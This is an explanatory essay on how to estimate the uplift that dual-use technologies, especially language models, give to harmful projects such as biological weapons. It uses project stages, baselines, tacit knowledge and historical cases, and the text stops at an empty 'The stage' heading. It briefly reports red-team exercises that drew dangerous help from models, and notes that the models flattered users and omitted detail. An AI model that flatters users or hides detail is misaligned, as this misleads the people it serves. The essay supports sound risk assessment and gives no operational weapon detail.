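# All-or-nothing claims about dual-use technologies, and how to estimate what a technology adds

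## Dual-use technologies and the stages of a harmful project

A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Encryption protects bank customers and also hides criminals' messages. Laboratory methods that help researchers make vaccines can also help someone who wants to spread disease. The danger such a technology adds is a matter of degree, though people who argue about it often claim that the technology either makes no difference or changes everything. Estimating the added danger requires dividing the harmful project into stages and examining what the technology contributes to each.

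The term has a narrower meaning in law. In a chapter on export control, Kanetake points out that virtually anything can serve two purposes, even a golf club, which can be sports equipment or a bludgeon. In export control, "dual-use" refers only to items with both civilian and military uses. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) apply both this meaning and the wider one, benefit against harm, to information technology. The two meanings overlap only partly. A fraudster who clones a voice does harm without any military involvement, while an army that uses satellite navigation to deliver food does no harm. Disputes about misuse concern the wider meaning.

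A map application shows how uneven the help from a dual-use technology can be. It can guide a burglar to a rented cottage as easily as it guides a family on holiday. Finding the house once took local knowledge or a long drive through the lanes, and now it takes seconds. But the application doesn't help the burglar get past the lock or the neighbour's dog, or sell the stolen goods. The claims that map applications help burglars "enormously" and "not at all" are therefore both true, but of different parts of the burglary.

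### Large language models and other AI tools

A large language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that learns from huge amounts of text to generate, translate and summarise language, so it can answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary words. People now argue about large language models more than any other technology, for two reasons. Hundreds of millions of people can ask them about any stage of any project. Also, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 when their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

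Other AI models train on biological data instead of ordinary text, and predict or design proteins and other biological molecules. They can do things that no chatbot does alone, but their users need to know what to put in and how to read what comes out. The reporter who wrote Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* has a doctorate in neuroscience, but she could make little of the results when she looked up a half-remembered protein in the public database of one such tool, AlphaFold. Developers now attach chat interfaces to specialised tools, which makes them easier to use, though Bengio and colleagues find little research on how much easier. Because these tools differ from chatbots, Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at Cambridge, asks people to say which kind of AI they mean before they judge it, partly to resist a habit of crediting AI with near-magical powers.

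### The stages

A stage is one part of a project that must succeed before the whole can succeed. Harmful projects differ a great deal in their details, but in general terms most of them pass through five:

1. intent: someone wants to do the harm, and goes on wanting it;
2. planning: they choose an aim and work out a way to reach it;
3. obtaining means: they get the money, equipment, access and people that the plan requires;
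4. making something work: they turn those means into something that performs as they intended;
5. using it undetected: they carry out the act before anybody notices and stops them.

A project fails if any necessary stage fails, however well the other stages go, although the person may try again. For example, a group with a perfect plan will still fail if it cannot carry the plan out.

The list is deliberately coarse, and researchers who want to measure something usually divide it further. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), for example, recommends that evaluators measure separately how well people find information, plan experiments, troubleshoot, carry out physical work and recover from failure. One reason is that existing studies range from written tests to work in a real laboratory, so a large gain in one study and a small gain in another may not contradict each other.

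Technical discussions can easily leave out intent because they tend to begin with someone who already has it, though very few people do. According to Transformer, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Few people have both the skill and the motive to carry one out. A new tool doesn't make an attack more likely when its user means no harm, but it could matter a good deal if it gave the skill to someone who had only the motive. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity policy specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, agrees in an interview with 80,000 Hours that intent is an important barrier, but adds that low intent is not zero intent. Sundaram raises the possibility that technology could also affect intent, because AI-generated narratives could make biological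 weapons seem more useful or necessary and so weaken the norm against them.

The last stage also gets too little attention. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. The cult had managed to produce the weapon but, according to the biosecurity specialist David Manheim in Transformer's account, had not worked out where and how to release it, and the attack killed far fewer people than the original plan might have. A tool that would have helped the cult with production poses a different risk from one that would have helped it with the release, even if both run in the same chat window. Most evaluations of AI and biological weapons have looked at design and production, and researchers know less about the operational side.

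Going through the stages one at a time can change an expert's mind. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the George Mason University scholar recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could produce a particular biological weapon. He first said it would be easy. She then asked him to take her through the process from beginning to end. At each step he thought of more knowledge or equipment the group would need, or expertise that no single person would have, and by the end he had decided it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists also changed their minds when she repeated the exercise with them.

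This anecdote involves only a handful of people and gives no probability. Listing obstacles may also push a person towards pessimism about a project, just as a quick glance pushes them towards confidence. But the exercise turned a general impression into a list of separate requirements, and one can ask what a new tool would do about each.

### Baseline and uplift

The baseline is what the same actor could do without the tool, using everything else available. A burglar without a map application still has road signs, a paper map and perhaps a relative who knows the area.

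Researchers can easily set the baseline too low by comparing a person who has a chatbot with a person who has nothing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people in the unassisted group of an experiment keep their web search, documentation and other usual resources, since taking these away would make the tool look more powerful than it is. The paper also finds that reports on red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, rarely include what a motivated person could have managed with conventional tools. An alarming answer shows that the model can produce it, but how much it helps someone depends on what they could have found or worked out anyway.

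Uplift is the improvement the tool causes over the baseline in success, speed, cost or the number of capable people. If two burglars in ten find the cottage with a paper map and nine in ten find it with the application, the uplift at that stage is seven more burglars in ten.

The word has spread through AI safety research, with small variations in meaning. Vaccaro and colleagues define "harmful capability uplift" as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm with an advanced model, beyond what conventional tools enable. In computer security, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses one form of it as a ratio, the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the baseline probability. In the burglars' case the ratio would be four and a half. The increase and the ratio describe the same improvement, but they can leave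 very different impressions, especially when the baseline is close to zero.

A chatbot can help a person produce a much better plan that they are still unable to carry out, in which case it provides uplift at the planning stage but not during execution. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for cases where an AI system improves an untrained person's practical skills until they can competently perform a complex technical task. Earlier studies had mostly tested whether access to AI improved people's plans or written protocols. In this study, participants attempted a common but complex task in a working laboratory, some with AI and the internet and others with the internet alone.

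### Bottlenecks and tacit knowledge

A bottleneck is the stage that most limits the chance or speed of finishing the project. If few burglars can open the locked cottage door, opening it is the bottleneck. Better maps would help more burglars find the cottage, but most of them still couldn't get in.

Sundaram places a bottleneck of this kind at the point where a biological project moves from the computer into the physical world, because designs need repeated testing there no matter what produced them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that the most restrictive stage limits the chance that the whole chain succeeds, so large gains from AI at the early, informational stages may add little to the actual risk unless there are also gains at later stages. This is a strong argument against judging how dangerous a model is by adding up its high test scores.

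The same work acknowledges a weakness in the simple chain model, which is that some stages can be passed by more than one route. A burglar who cannot open the door may find a window. Where such substitutes exist, the bottleneck protects less than the model suggests, and a tool may do harm by revealing another route even if it doesn't help with the original one. Bottlenecks also move, because once a tool has made one stage easy, another becomes the limit. Help with that stage can then add a lot, even if it added little a year earlier.

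The bottleneck people mention most in biology is tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained by practice and hard to pass on in words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that experienced biologists will say cells look "happy" but find it very hard to explain to a beginner what a happy cell looks like.

Her interviews with former weapons scientists suggest how long such knowledge can take to acquire. On Hear This Idea, she describes a Soviet facility whose founders recruited very capable civilian virologists in the 1970s. Even with instructors from another weapons facility, the virologists needed about five years to develop expertise specific to weapons. American scientists, who had begun without predecessors, told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. These were state programmes with state ambitions, so the figures do not apply to a small group with a cruder aim. But they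 suggest that published information and general scientific talent were not enough on their own.

It is now disputed whether AI leaves the barrier of tacit knowledge in place. The non-profit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test from problems that practitioners solve by experience. Test-takers see a description or picture of a failed experiment and must explain what went wrong. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions within their own specialities, while the best AI model of early 2025 answered about 45%. Teams of experts reached about 40%. He thinks these results refute the claim that tacit knowledge would always be a barrier.

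The result fits a suggestion that Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, made in Transformer. Some knowledge may be called tacit only because people need years of experience to remember and connect so many scattered facts, which a language model can do without that experience. That would explain how a model could diagnose failed experiments, but not physical skills such as steady hands, which Moulange concedes are hard to test with written questions. So "tacit knowledge" includes at least judgement about what went wrong and skill in doing the work, and a model may provide a lot of the judgement but very little of the skill.

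### Two extreme verdicts and a better question

In an all-or-nothing judgement, a technology is either no help or decisive help to a harmful project. People sometimes informally describe the jump between the two as going from "zero to 100".

Large language models, like earlier technologies, have attracted all-or-nothing claims. Some people say a chatbot adds nothing, because everything it knows is already on the internet and the hard part is physical. Others say it enables any subscriber who wants to hurt people to obtain mass-casualty weapons. Sundaram finds that published assessments of language models cover much of this range, from serious alarm to the view that they are roughly equivalent to ordinary internet searching.

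Each verdict takes something true about one stage and applies it to the whole project. Information can be public and still be hard to use, and Götting sees a stark difference between typing a question to get a synthesised answer and searching for the pieces, probably without success. Yet a quick answer can leave every later stage as hard as before. Both verdicts also ignore who is using the technology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that lone actors will mainly gain information and troubleshooting support, while expertise and physical work continue to hold them back. It predicts that states will gain less in relative terms because they already have so much, though a modest improvement to a well-equipped programme could matter more in absolute terms.

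A useful question about a dual-use technology specifies how much it helps, whom it helps, at which stage, and compared with what. For example, a study could measure how much more often people without laboratory training complete a particular task with a chatbot than with a search engine and instructional videos, though the study might be expensive. Evidence could not settle a question as broad as "Does AI enable bioterrorism?"

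To estimate what a technology adds, an analyst first specifies the actor, the stage and the baseline, and then works out how far help at that stage would change the whole project's chances of success. The analyst next gathers evidence from controlled trials where researchers can run them safely, and from expert judgement and risk models where they cannot. The result finally goes to the people who must decide what safeguards the technology needs.

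## Why new technologies are judged either harmless or decisive

People have repeatedly judged dual-use technologies to be either harmless or decisive, and they have been wrong in both directions. The record of such judgements is longest for biological weapons, because officials and scientists have warned since the 1980s that each advance in biology would make these weapons easy to produce.

### Technologies that people called decisive

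In 1986 Douglas Feith, then a US deputy assistant secretary of defense, told a congressional committee that biotechnology now meant "new and better biological weapons" for any country willing to break the norm against them. He called the techniques simple and quick to use. Thirty years later James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, gave Congress a similar warning about gene editing, citing its low cost and wide distribution. *Anticipating emerging biotechnology threats* (Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2018) recounts both warnings and finds little evidence that any state or terrorist group used the new techniques to make a biological weapon in the decades between them. The Soviet Union did try genetic engineering, but technical, organisational and economic obstacles kept it from developing viable weapons that way.

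Feith was worried about countries, but the worry spread to amateurs with synthetic biology, a field that set out in the early 2000s to make biology easier to engineer. In 2008 Markus Schmidt, who led a European project on the field's ethical and social issues, asked readers to imagine practically anybody of average intelligence creating new organisms in a garage. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) compared such claims with what was happening in laboratories. Professional researchers were still struggling with every step, and many of the standard biological parts that were supposed to fit together did not work reliably. Members of an amateur group in Manchester reported that they had needed weeks just to learn to use a pipette properly.

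CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place, attracted the same claims after researchers adapted it for gene editing in 2012. Some scientists suggested that an amateur could do advanced work with it unnoticed in a garage. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that professionals were still making edits in the wrong places and publishing results that other laboratories had trouble repeating. Like the claims about synthetic biology, these claims left out the stage of making something work.

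Nuclear technology is a similar case. Libya bought centrifuges, machines that can enrich uranium for a bomb, from a smuggling network based in Pakistan, and Iraq obtained centrifuge technology from a German supplier. Because both countries had the equipment, outside observers assumed they could now enrich uranium. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Hear This Idea, the equipment later turned up still in its delivery crates. Neither country had people who knew how to use it, and some parts that local industry couldn't make were missing.

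In 2022 scientists at a company that designs drug molecules with AI reported that they had used their model to generate toxic molecules instead of useful ones. It produced tens of thousands, some close to known chemical weapons. But nobody made any of them, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that nobody knew whether they could be made. This gap is familiar in the drug industry, where a promising idea on paper can fail after fifteen years of work. The exercise showed how easily someone could use a drug-design tool to plan harm, but it provided no evidence about any later stage.

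An earlier alarm began in May 2013, when Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, published the design of a plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. Within days people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and politicians warned that anyone would soon be able to print an undetectable weapon. But the pistol had to be reloaded after each shot, and it could break. Few criminals in the United States used printed guns in the following years, because most had easier ways to get a better one. The warnings did not account for the difficulty of making a reliable gun from the files, or for the guns criminals could already get. They were premature but had some basis, because hobbyists kept improving the designs. In December 2024 police said that the man they had arrested over the killing of the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare was carrying a partly printed pistol.

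### Technologies that people dismissed

People who think a technology is unimportant seldom testify to a committee about it, so mistaken dismissals are recorded less often than mistaken warnings. The written record therefore probably makes overstatement look more common, relative to dismissal, than it is.

Islamic State fighters were using small consumer drones in attacks in Iraq by 2017, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 both armies used cheap drones in enormous numbers. A hobbyist's drone had been easy to regard as a toy because it carries very little, flies for perhaps half an hour and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Those limits on a single drone were real, but anyone who judged by them alone missed how much an army could do with thousands of replaceable ones, particularly in finding targets, where small units had previously had little help from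 the air.

The 2024 assessments of language models and biological weapons are a more delicate case. In September, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI in its current form was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years. They argued that much, and perhaps all, of what chatbots offered was already available to anyone with above-average search skills, and cited British intelligence experts who had likened AI to an extremely junior analyst in 2023. That December, researchers from several universities and companies reviewed the literature and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk.

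Developers soon took precautions against the risk these verdicts had dismissed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people with basic technical training. Other developers took similar steps that year. A precaution doesn't prove that the danger is real, and a forecast about attacks can hold even while the tools improve. But the comparison with a search engine was soon out of date. It covered finding information and overlooked the help a model might give when an experiment fails, and by early 2025 the best models were outscoring expert virologists on written troubleshooting problems.

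### Judging the tool without its user

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mainly objects that such assessments treat a technology as if it worked by itself. She mentions a former student who studied a machine that biologists everywhere use to copy DNA. The machine automated only one part of the process, and people still had to solve the problems it created. A trained user can recognise such a problem and find its source, but a beginner may not know whether the machine has failed or they have made a mistake.

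Someone who looked only at the documents would have rated Libya and the Soviet Union as equally alarming, though the two countries differed greatly in their ability to use the stolen or smuggled nuclear information they received. Libya got a bomb design along with its centrifuges, but it had no nuclear industry and would have had to build up the necessary physics and engineering before it could use the design. The Soviet Union, which received American bomb secrets from the spy Klaus Fuchs, already had brilliant physicists and its own programme. Even so, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, its scientists had to check the information and ended up redoing much of the work they had hoped to skip.

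Her interviewer also inferred that a tool adds little danger if it is useful only to ten people who could already complete a project. The important number is how many people could succeed with the tool but would fail without it. But the tool might make those ten people faster or more reliable, which would also count as uplift.

Ignoring a tool's user can also make the tool look harmless. A consumer drone has no military value until somebody works out how an army can use it, but soldiers with a strong reason to work that out did so quickly.

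### Taking one solved stage for the whole

A more specific mistake is to conclude that a whole project has become easy because one stage has. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces part of this habit to nuclear weapons. The material for a nuclear bomb is scarce, expensive to produce and hard to hide, so analysts learned to ask who could get it. They then asked the same question about biological weapons, where the means looked easy to obtain because much of the equipment is sold commercially for civilian purposes. They mistakenly assumed that obtaining the means was the bottleneck there too, and concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make.

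For example, a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered a short piece of a dangerous virus's DNA, delivered to a home address. His story presented this as a sign of how easily terrorists could obtain the ingredients of a weapon. Jefferson and colleagues answer that the delivery was only the first step in a complicated process, and that the later steps required expertise and equipment an amateur would lack. The story exposed a weakness in how companies handled orders, but it did not show that the buyer could have done anything with the DNA.

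Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the same criticism of recent work on AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that most assessments address only whether a lone actor or small group could design a biological agent. Turning an agent into a weapon involves further stages, each of which needs different skills and can fail in new ways.

Her best evidence is a Soviet weapon that scientists designed at one institute and sent to another site for production. The receiving staff had a sample and 400 pages of documentation, but they tried for two years and failed. The designers then came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the new site still took three more years. Even then, the weapon they produced differed from the original. Production alone took a capable state five years, even with a working design and complete written instructions.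 This was an old programme with its own equipment and management, so another project could take more or less time. But the case does rule out the assumption that good instructions are almost all a project needs.

### Taking one unsolved stage for a permanent barrier

The opposite mistake is to find one stage that is still difficult and assume it will stay difficult. This mistake is central to the argument over "de-skilling", the idea that new technology removes the need for trained people.

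Jefferson and colleagues call it a myth that engineering makes a whole production process available to everybody, though they don't mean the idea is simply false. They accept that engineering can reduce the need for craft skill in parts of the process, but some parts may become more complex. Scientists at a workshop they held compared this with aircraft. Manufacturers build planes systematically from well-understood parts, but an ordinary person still can't build one and fly it.

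They also draw on studies of iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer living cells. The teams worked with synthetic biology's standard parts but still relied on senior scientists for guidance, and the students with biological training did most of the laboratory work. This suggests that synthetic biology had not removed the need for skill. One student planned to split time between computer modelling and the laboratory but gave up the laboratory after a few weeks, because there wasn't time to both learn the basics and apply them.

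These examples reflect a distinction between three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first could be written down, but nobody has done so. The second is physical skill, which a person gets only by practising. The third belongs to a team whose members have learned to combine what they know, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An AI system could plausibly supply much of the first kind. The critics base their case on the other two, and on her point that people without a scientific background can't tell when a model's instructions contain a serious error.

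The standard reply is that future tools may make easy what has been difficult so far. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye agreed that tacit knowledge was one of the most important barriers to biological weapons, but they described synthetic biology as a "sustained, well-funded assault" on the need for it. On this view, the failures of students and amateurs show only that synthetic biology had not yet removed that need. Jefferson and colleagues have a good answer to the claim that it already had, but their evidence is much weaker against the prediction that it eventually will.

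CRISPR shows how quickly a list of unsolved problems can go out of date. British and American regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023, about five years after Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described its unreliability. Well-equipped companies developed that treatment over many years, so it doesn't support the claim about garages, but it does show that trained people had learned to manage problems that once looked like a strong reason for doubt.

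Scientists have also assumed that what they could not do was impossible. During the Cold War, Soviet researchers reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western laboratories could not match, and some Western scientists thought the results were made up. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the researchers visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts how to grease the thread that held the crystal. The Soviets had used a trace of oil from human skin, while the British used animal fat. Within about a year the British got the same results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tells this story to explain how slowly tacit knowledge passes from person to person. It also shows how quickly people can overcome an apparent barrier once they have seen that it can be done.

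Her interviewer pressed her on this, asking whether she would worry about an automatic assistant that could look at a dish of cells, tell whether they were healthy and suggest what had gone wrong. She doubted that a machine could capture tacit knowledge in that way, and said a human would always have to be involved at some point. She may well be right about the need for a human. Her doubt about tacit knowledge is harder to maintain now that models do well on problems about failed experiments, though diagnosing a fault on a written test still falls short of guiding a beginner through hands-on work.

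The two sides also disagree about why past programmes failed. The interviewer noticed that many of the groups and governments that had tried to make biological weapons were badly run, and worried that the next one might have a competent manager. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy causes bad management, because leaders of a hidden programme choose people for loyalty over skill and keep their scientists from talking to one another. In South Africa's programme, for instance, a dentist ran one of the facilities. If she is right, bad management will remain a barrier for future secret programmes. But a tool that let a secret programme operate with fewer specialists would also weaken this barrier, because its leaders would have fewer people to trust and keep apart.

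Few people have ever attempted a biological attack, so the shortage of successful ones cannot alone show how hard the weapons are to make. A long quiet period would be expected if they were very hard to make, but also if hardly anyone wanted them. Historical evidence is a good guide to how difficult the work has been, and for whom. A forecast about new tools needs separate evidence about those tools, and any estimate of what they add should state the date it applies to.

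### Binary bias

People may also turn a matter of degree into a yes or no simply because a yes or no is easier to think about. *The Binary Bias*, by the psychologists Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil, reports studies with 1,851 participants on how people summarise evidence of varying strength. Participants tended to sort the evidence into two categories and neglect how strong each piece was.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes one of the six studies. Fisher and Keil randomly assigned 605 people to a topic, such as scientific reports or consumer reviews. Each person saw 17 claims about how one thing affects another. One claim might be that a new medication made people twice as likely to feel hungry, and another that it made them four times less likely. Participants then chose the rating that best matched their overall impression.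 For each set, Fisher and Keil calculated an "imbalance score", the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other, counting weak and strong claims alike. If five weak claims pointed one way and three very strong ones the other, the score would be two in favour of the weak side. Participants' impressions followed this score, and were also influenced by the first claim they saw.

The effect also appeared when the researchers used charts and verbal descriptions, and when people judged menu prices or factories' carbon emissions. None of the studies concerned dangerous technologies, and summarising 17 short claims online is different from spending months on a threat assessment. Still, the bias would help to explain both extremes. A reader who divides studies into "helps" and "doesn't help" will treat a 5% improvement the same as a tenfold one. A reader who draws the line at "makes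 the whole project possible" will judge both harmless.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that debate about each new technology goes from zero to 100. She would like analysts to ask how much a technology helps, which could be nothing, half a percent or ten percent, and she considers even ten percent a lot.

### Vivid scenarios

A detailed story about an attack is easier to remember than a table of partial results. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked undergraduates to use chatbots to find out how someone might obtain a dangerous virus. Within an hour the chatbots had given advice on several parts of the task. *Science* covered the exercise, a series of reports followed, and by the end of the year heads of government were voicing the same concern. The exercise was thin evidence of uplift, because nobody tested whether the advice worked and no second group attempted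 the task with only a search engine. Lentzos and colleagues add that experts often train on worst cases, such as the smallpox outbreak simulated in the 2001 exercise Dark Winter.

Experience normally corrects exaggerated beliefs, but hardly anyone has experience making biological weapons. Several countries still run nuclear weapons programmes, and their staff can say when a scheme is unrealistic. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet programme closed in the early 1990s. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this lack of experience is one reason the belief that biological weapons are easy to make has been so hard to change.

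Media coverage only partly explains why people misjudge risks. Psychologists long assumed that people misjudge how often dramatic deaths, such as murders and fires, occur because news outlets report them so much more than heart attacks. But research by Thorsten Pachur, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, found that people's perception of a risk depends more on deaths among those they know than on media coverage (Technical University of Munich, 2024). Almost nobody knows a victim of a biological attack, so if the finding applies to rare threats, which is uncertain, many people could dismiss a danger that the headlines exaggerate.

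### Incentives

Officials, companies and researchers can all have reasons to prefer a simple verdict. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, apply the social scientist Steve Rayner's argument that institutions exclude knowledge that would undermine their goals. This can happen without anyone lying or even noticing. Marris and colleagues think tacit knowledge is uncomfortable in this way for two groups. Promoters of synthetic biology have promised to make biology easy to engineer, and a continuing need for craft skill makes that promise less impressive. Security organisations justify their work partly by the threat that easily engineered biology would create, so the need for craft skill weakens that justification too.

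They name six influential reports on biotechnology and security that never use the term "tacit knowledge". They also compare two articles by Jonathan Tucker, a prominent expert on chemical and biological weapons. Other authors had cited his 2006 article, which left the concept out, 96 times, and his 2011 article, which discussed it in depth, only five times. The older article had been out five years longer, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

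Marris and colleagues observed the same institutions ignoring tacit knowledge in one setting and bringing it up in another, where it served their aims. A scientist could, for instance, tell a funder that a technique will soon let anyone engineer biology, and tell a regulator that the same technique is too difficult to misuse. A company that sells AI models can also gain from either verdict, because alarm about its models makes them seem powerful, while reassurance helps it avoid regulation.

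Sceptics have interests as well. Scholars who have spent their careers on the social side of science gain authority when people accept that skills and organisations matter more than tools, just as biosecurity specialists do when people accept that the threat is growing. But having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false. In 2017 researchers reported that CRISPR had caused large numbers of unexpected mutations in mice, and shares in the two largest companies developing CRISPR therapies fell by nearly 15% in a day. Scientists at those companies, who had money at stake, objected that the study used only two treated mice and one untreated one, and that the mutations might have been inherited. Independent scientists raised similar objections, and in 2018 the journal retracted the paper because it lacked the necessary controls.

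### Listing requirements and listing routes

These errors come partly from judging a project as a whole, so it seems sensible to divide it into parts. But the way an estimator divides it can raise or lower the estimate.

The former weapons scientists who went through the stages for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley called the work easy at first, but they grew more doubtful as they added more requirements.

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed that people usually judge an event more likely when its description lists specific ways it could happen. Psychologists call this unpacking. For example, "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death by accident", although the two mean the same thing.

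Experts do this too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above". The other half were also given three diagnoses that the first list had left under "none of the above". The first group gave the unnamed possibilities a probability of 50%, while the second group's estimates for the same possibilities added up to 69%. Gastroenteritis was on both lists, and the first group put it at 31% and the second at 16%.

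In a second experiment, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving, live between one and ten years, or live longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to about 100%, but they came to 164%. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that this happens because a list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, and because naming a possibility draws attention to it even when they had not forgotten it.

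The weapons scientists listed requirements, and every requirement is a way for the project to fail. Tversky and Koehler found that people judge an event less likely when the ways it could fail to happen are listed separately. Their theory therefore predicts that the scientists would become more doubtful, which fits the interviews. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had instead asked for all the different ways a group might get past each obstacle, the scientists might have become more confident.

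Requirements and routes also have opposite effects on the real probability of success. A project must meet all its requirements but needs only one route past each obstacle, so an estimate that overlooks a requirement is too high and one that overlooks a route is too low. Suppose that a burglar must find a cottage, get in and sell what he steals, and that he has a 70% chance at each stage if he reaches it. His chance of managing all three is about 34%. If he can also try a window, which works half the time after he fails at the door, his chance of getting in rises to 85% and his chance of completing the burglary to about 42%. Someone who lists only requirements will miss the window, while someone who concentrates on ways in may forget that the burglar must also sell the goods.

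An estimator therefore has to make both lists, in similar detail. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of specificity. A longer list doesn't guarantee a better estimate, since the doctors in Tel Aviv overestimated every outcome they were asked about. Unpacking can even lower a judged probability when the examples listed are unusual. It is safer to write down the ways a particular actor could meet each requirement, with and without the new tool, before giving any of them a probability. It also helps to ask more than one expert because, as the interviewer on Hear This Idea pointed out, a specialist who walks through the process remembers the difficulties in their own part and can easily miss those in other people's.

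## Choosing the actor, the stage and the baseline

An analyst can use evidence to answer "Does this technology help?" only after choosing the actor, the stage, the baseline and the outcome to measure. Each choice can change the estimated effect, sometimes from large to negligible.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It leaves state programmes and other biological weapons for separate analysis. By contrast, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

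### The actor

In 2024 Moulange and his colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience sorted potential attackers into five types. Novices have little training and few resources. Highly capable individuals have at least a doctorate in one field but lack some of the expertise a project needs. The other three types are groups, ranging up to state programmes. The more capable groups have more people, money and know-how, and are better at avoiding the police and intelligence services.

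The researchers concluded that AI would help most in the middle of this range. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that a novice who gets good advice from a chatbot will still fail at something else. At the other end, the Soviet programme could already produce pandemic viruses in the 1980s, so AI could add little unless a state wanted something worse than any known disease. In the middle, a trained scientist can act on good advice but still lacks some of what the project requires. Moulange sees the same pattern in programming, where AI tools help professional engineers much more than people who have never written code.

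Many AI companies initially assumed the opposite, that novices would benefit first because they had the most to learn. Moulange suspects that convenience also played a part, since undergraduates are cheaper and more plentiful test subjects than people with doctorates. The few trials that cover both groups are small, but he thinks they broadly support his view that experts benefit first. Exercises in which companies asked experts to draw dangerous help out of their models also support it. According to Transformer, the models generally made experts' research faster but confused novices, because they flattered users, left out detail and showed poor strategic judgement.

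Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Moulange, pictured the argument as an S-shaped curve, with expertise on the horizontal axis and the chance of success on the vertical axis. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the same gain in expertise raises the chance of success most for people in the middle. A common curve of this shape is the logistic function, which gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the actor's skill relative to the difficulty of the task. Suppose a tool adds 1 to everybody's s, and a novice starts at −5, a trained scientist at −0.5 and an expert team at 4.

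| Actor | Chance without the tool | Chance with the tool | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 percentage points |
| Trained scientist | 38% | 62% | 24 percentage points |
| Expert team | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 percentage points |

The scientist's chance rises by more than twenty times as much as the novice's in absolute terms. But the novice's chance has multiplied by 2.7 and the scientist's by 1.6, so ranking them by ratio alone would put the novice first. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real curve. A tool might also move some users further than others. If it explained every step and caught every mistake, it might move novices furthest, and the peak would shift towards them.

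Wiblin also gave the main reason to worry about novices, which is that there are far more of them. Groups are rarer because most people refuse when asked to help make a weapon. With the figures in the table, the tool produces about 11 extra successes for every 1,000 novices who try and about 5 for every 20 scientists who try. Novices therefore account for more of the extra successes once the novices who try outnumber the scientists who try by about 22 to one, but nobody knows how many of either would try.

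In an essay that Transformer quotes, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, fears that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that sooner or later one of them will kill millions if AI makes it easy. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors. The two sides could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about how many novices would try, or about how much more harm a skilled attacker would do after succeeding.

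Which group gains most also depends on how difficult the project is. If nobody has managed it, perhaps only a state or a leading academic laboratory is close enough for help to matter. If it is fairly simple, everyone with training can already do it, and novices gain most. Even "state" may be too broad. Moulange notes that, according to the US State Department, North Korea cannot do everything that the most sophisticated programmes might want, which would put it nearer the steep part of the curve than the Soviet Union was.

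Companies often don't specify the actor when they set risk thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of a threshold based on whether a model can automate attacks on well-defended computers, without specifying whether the user is a novice or an expert. A company that tested the model only with novices could report a low risk and miss substantial help to experts.

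### The stage

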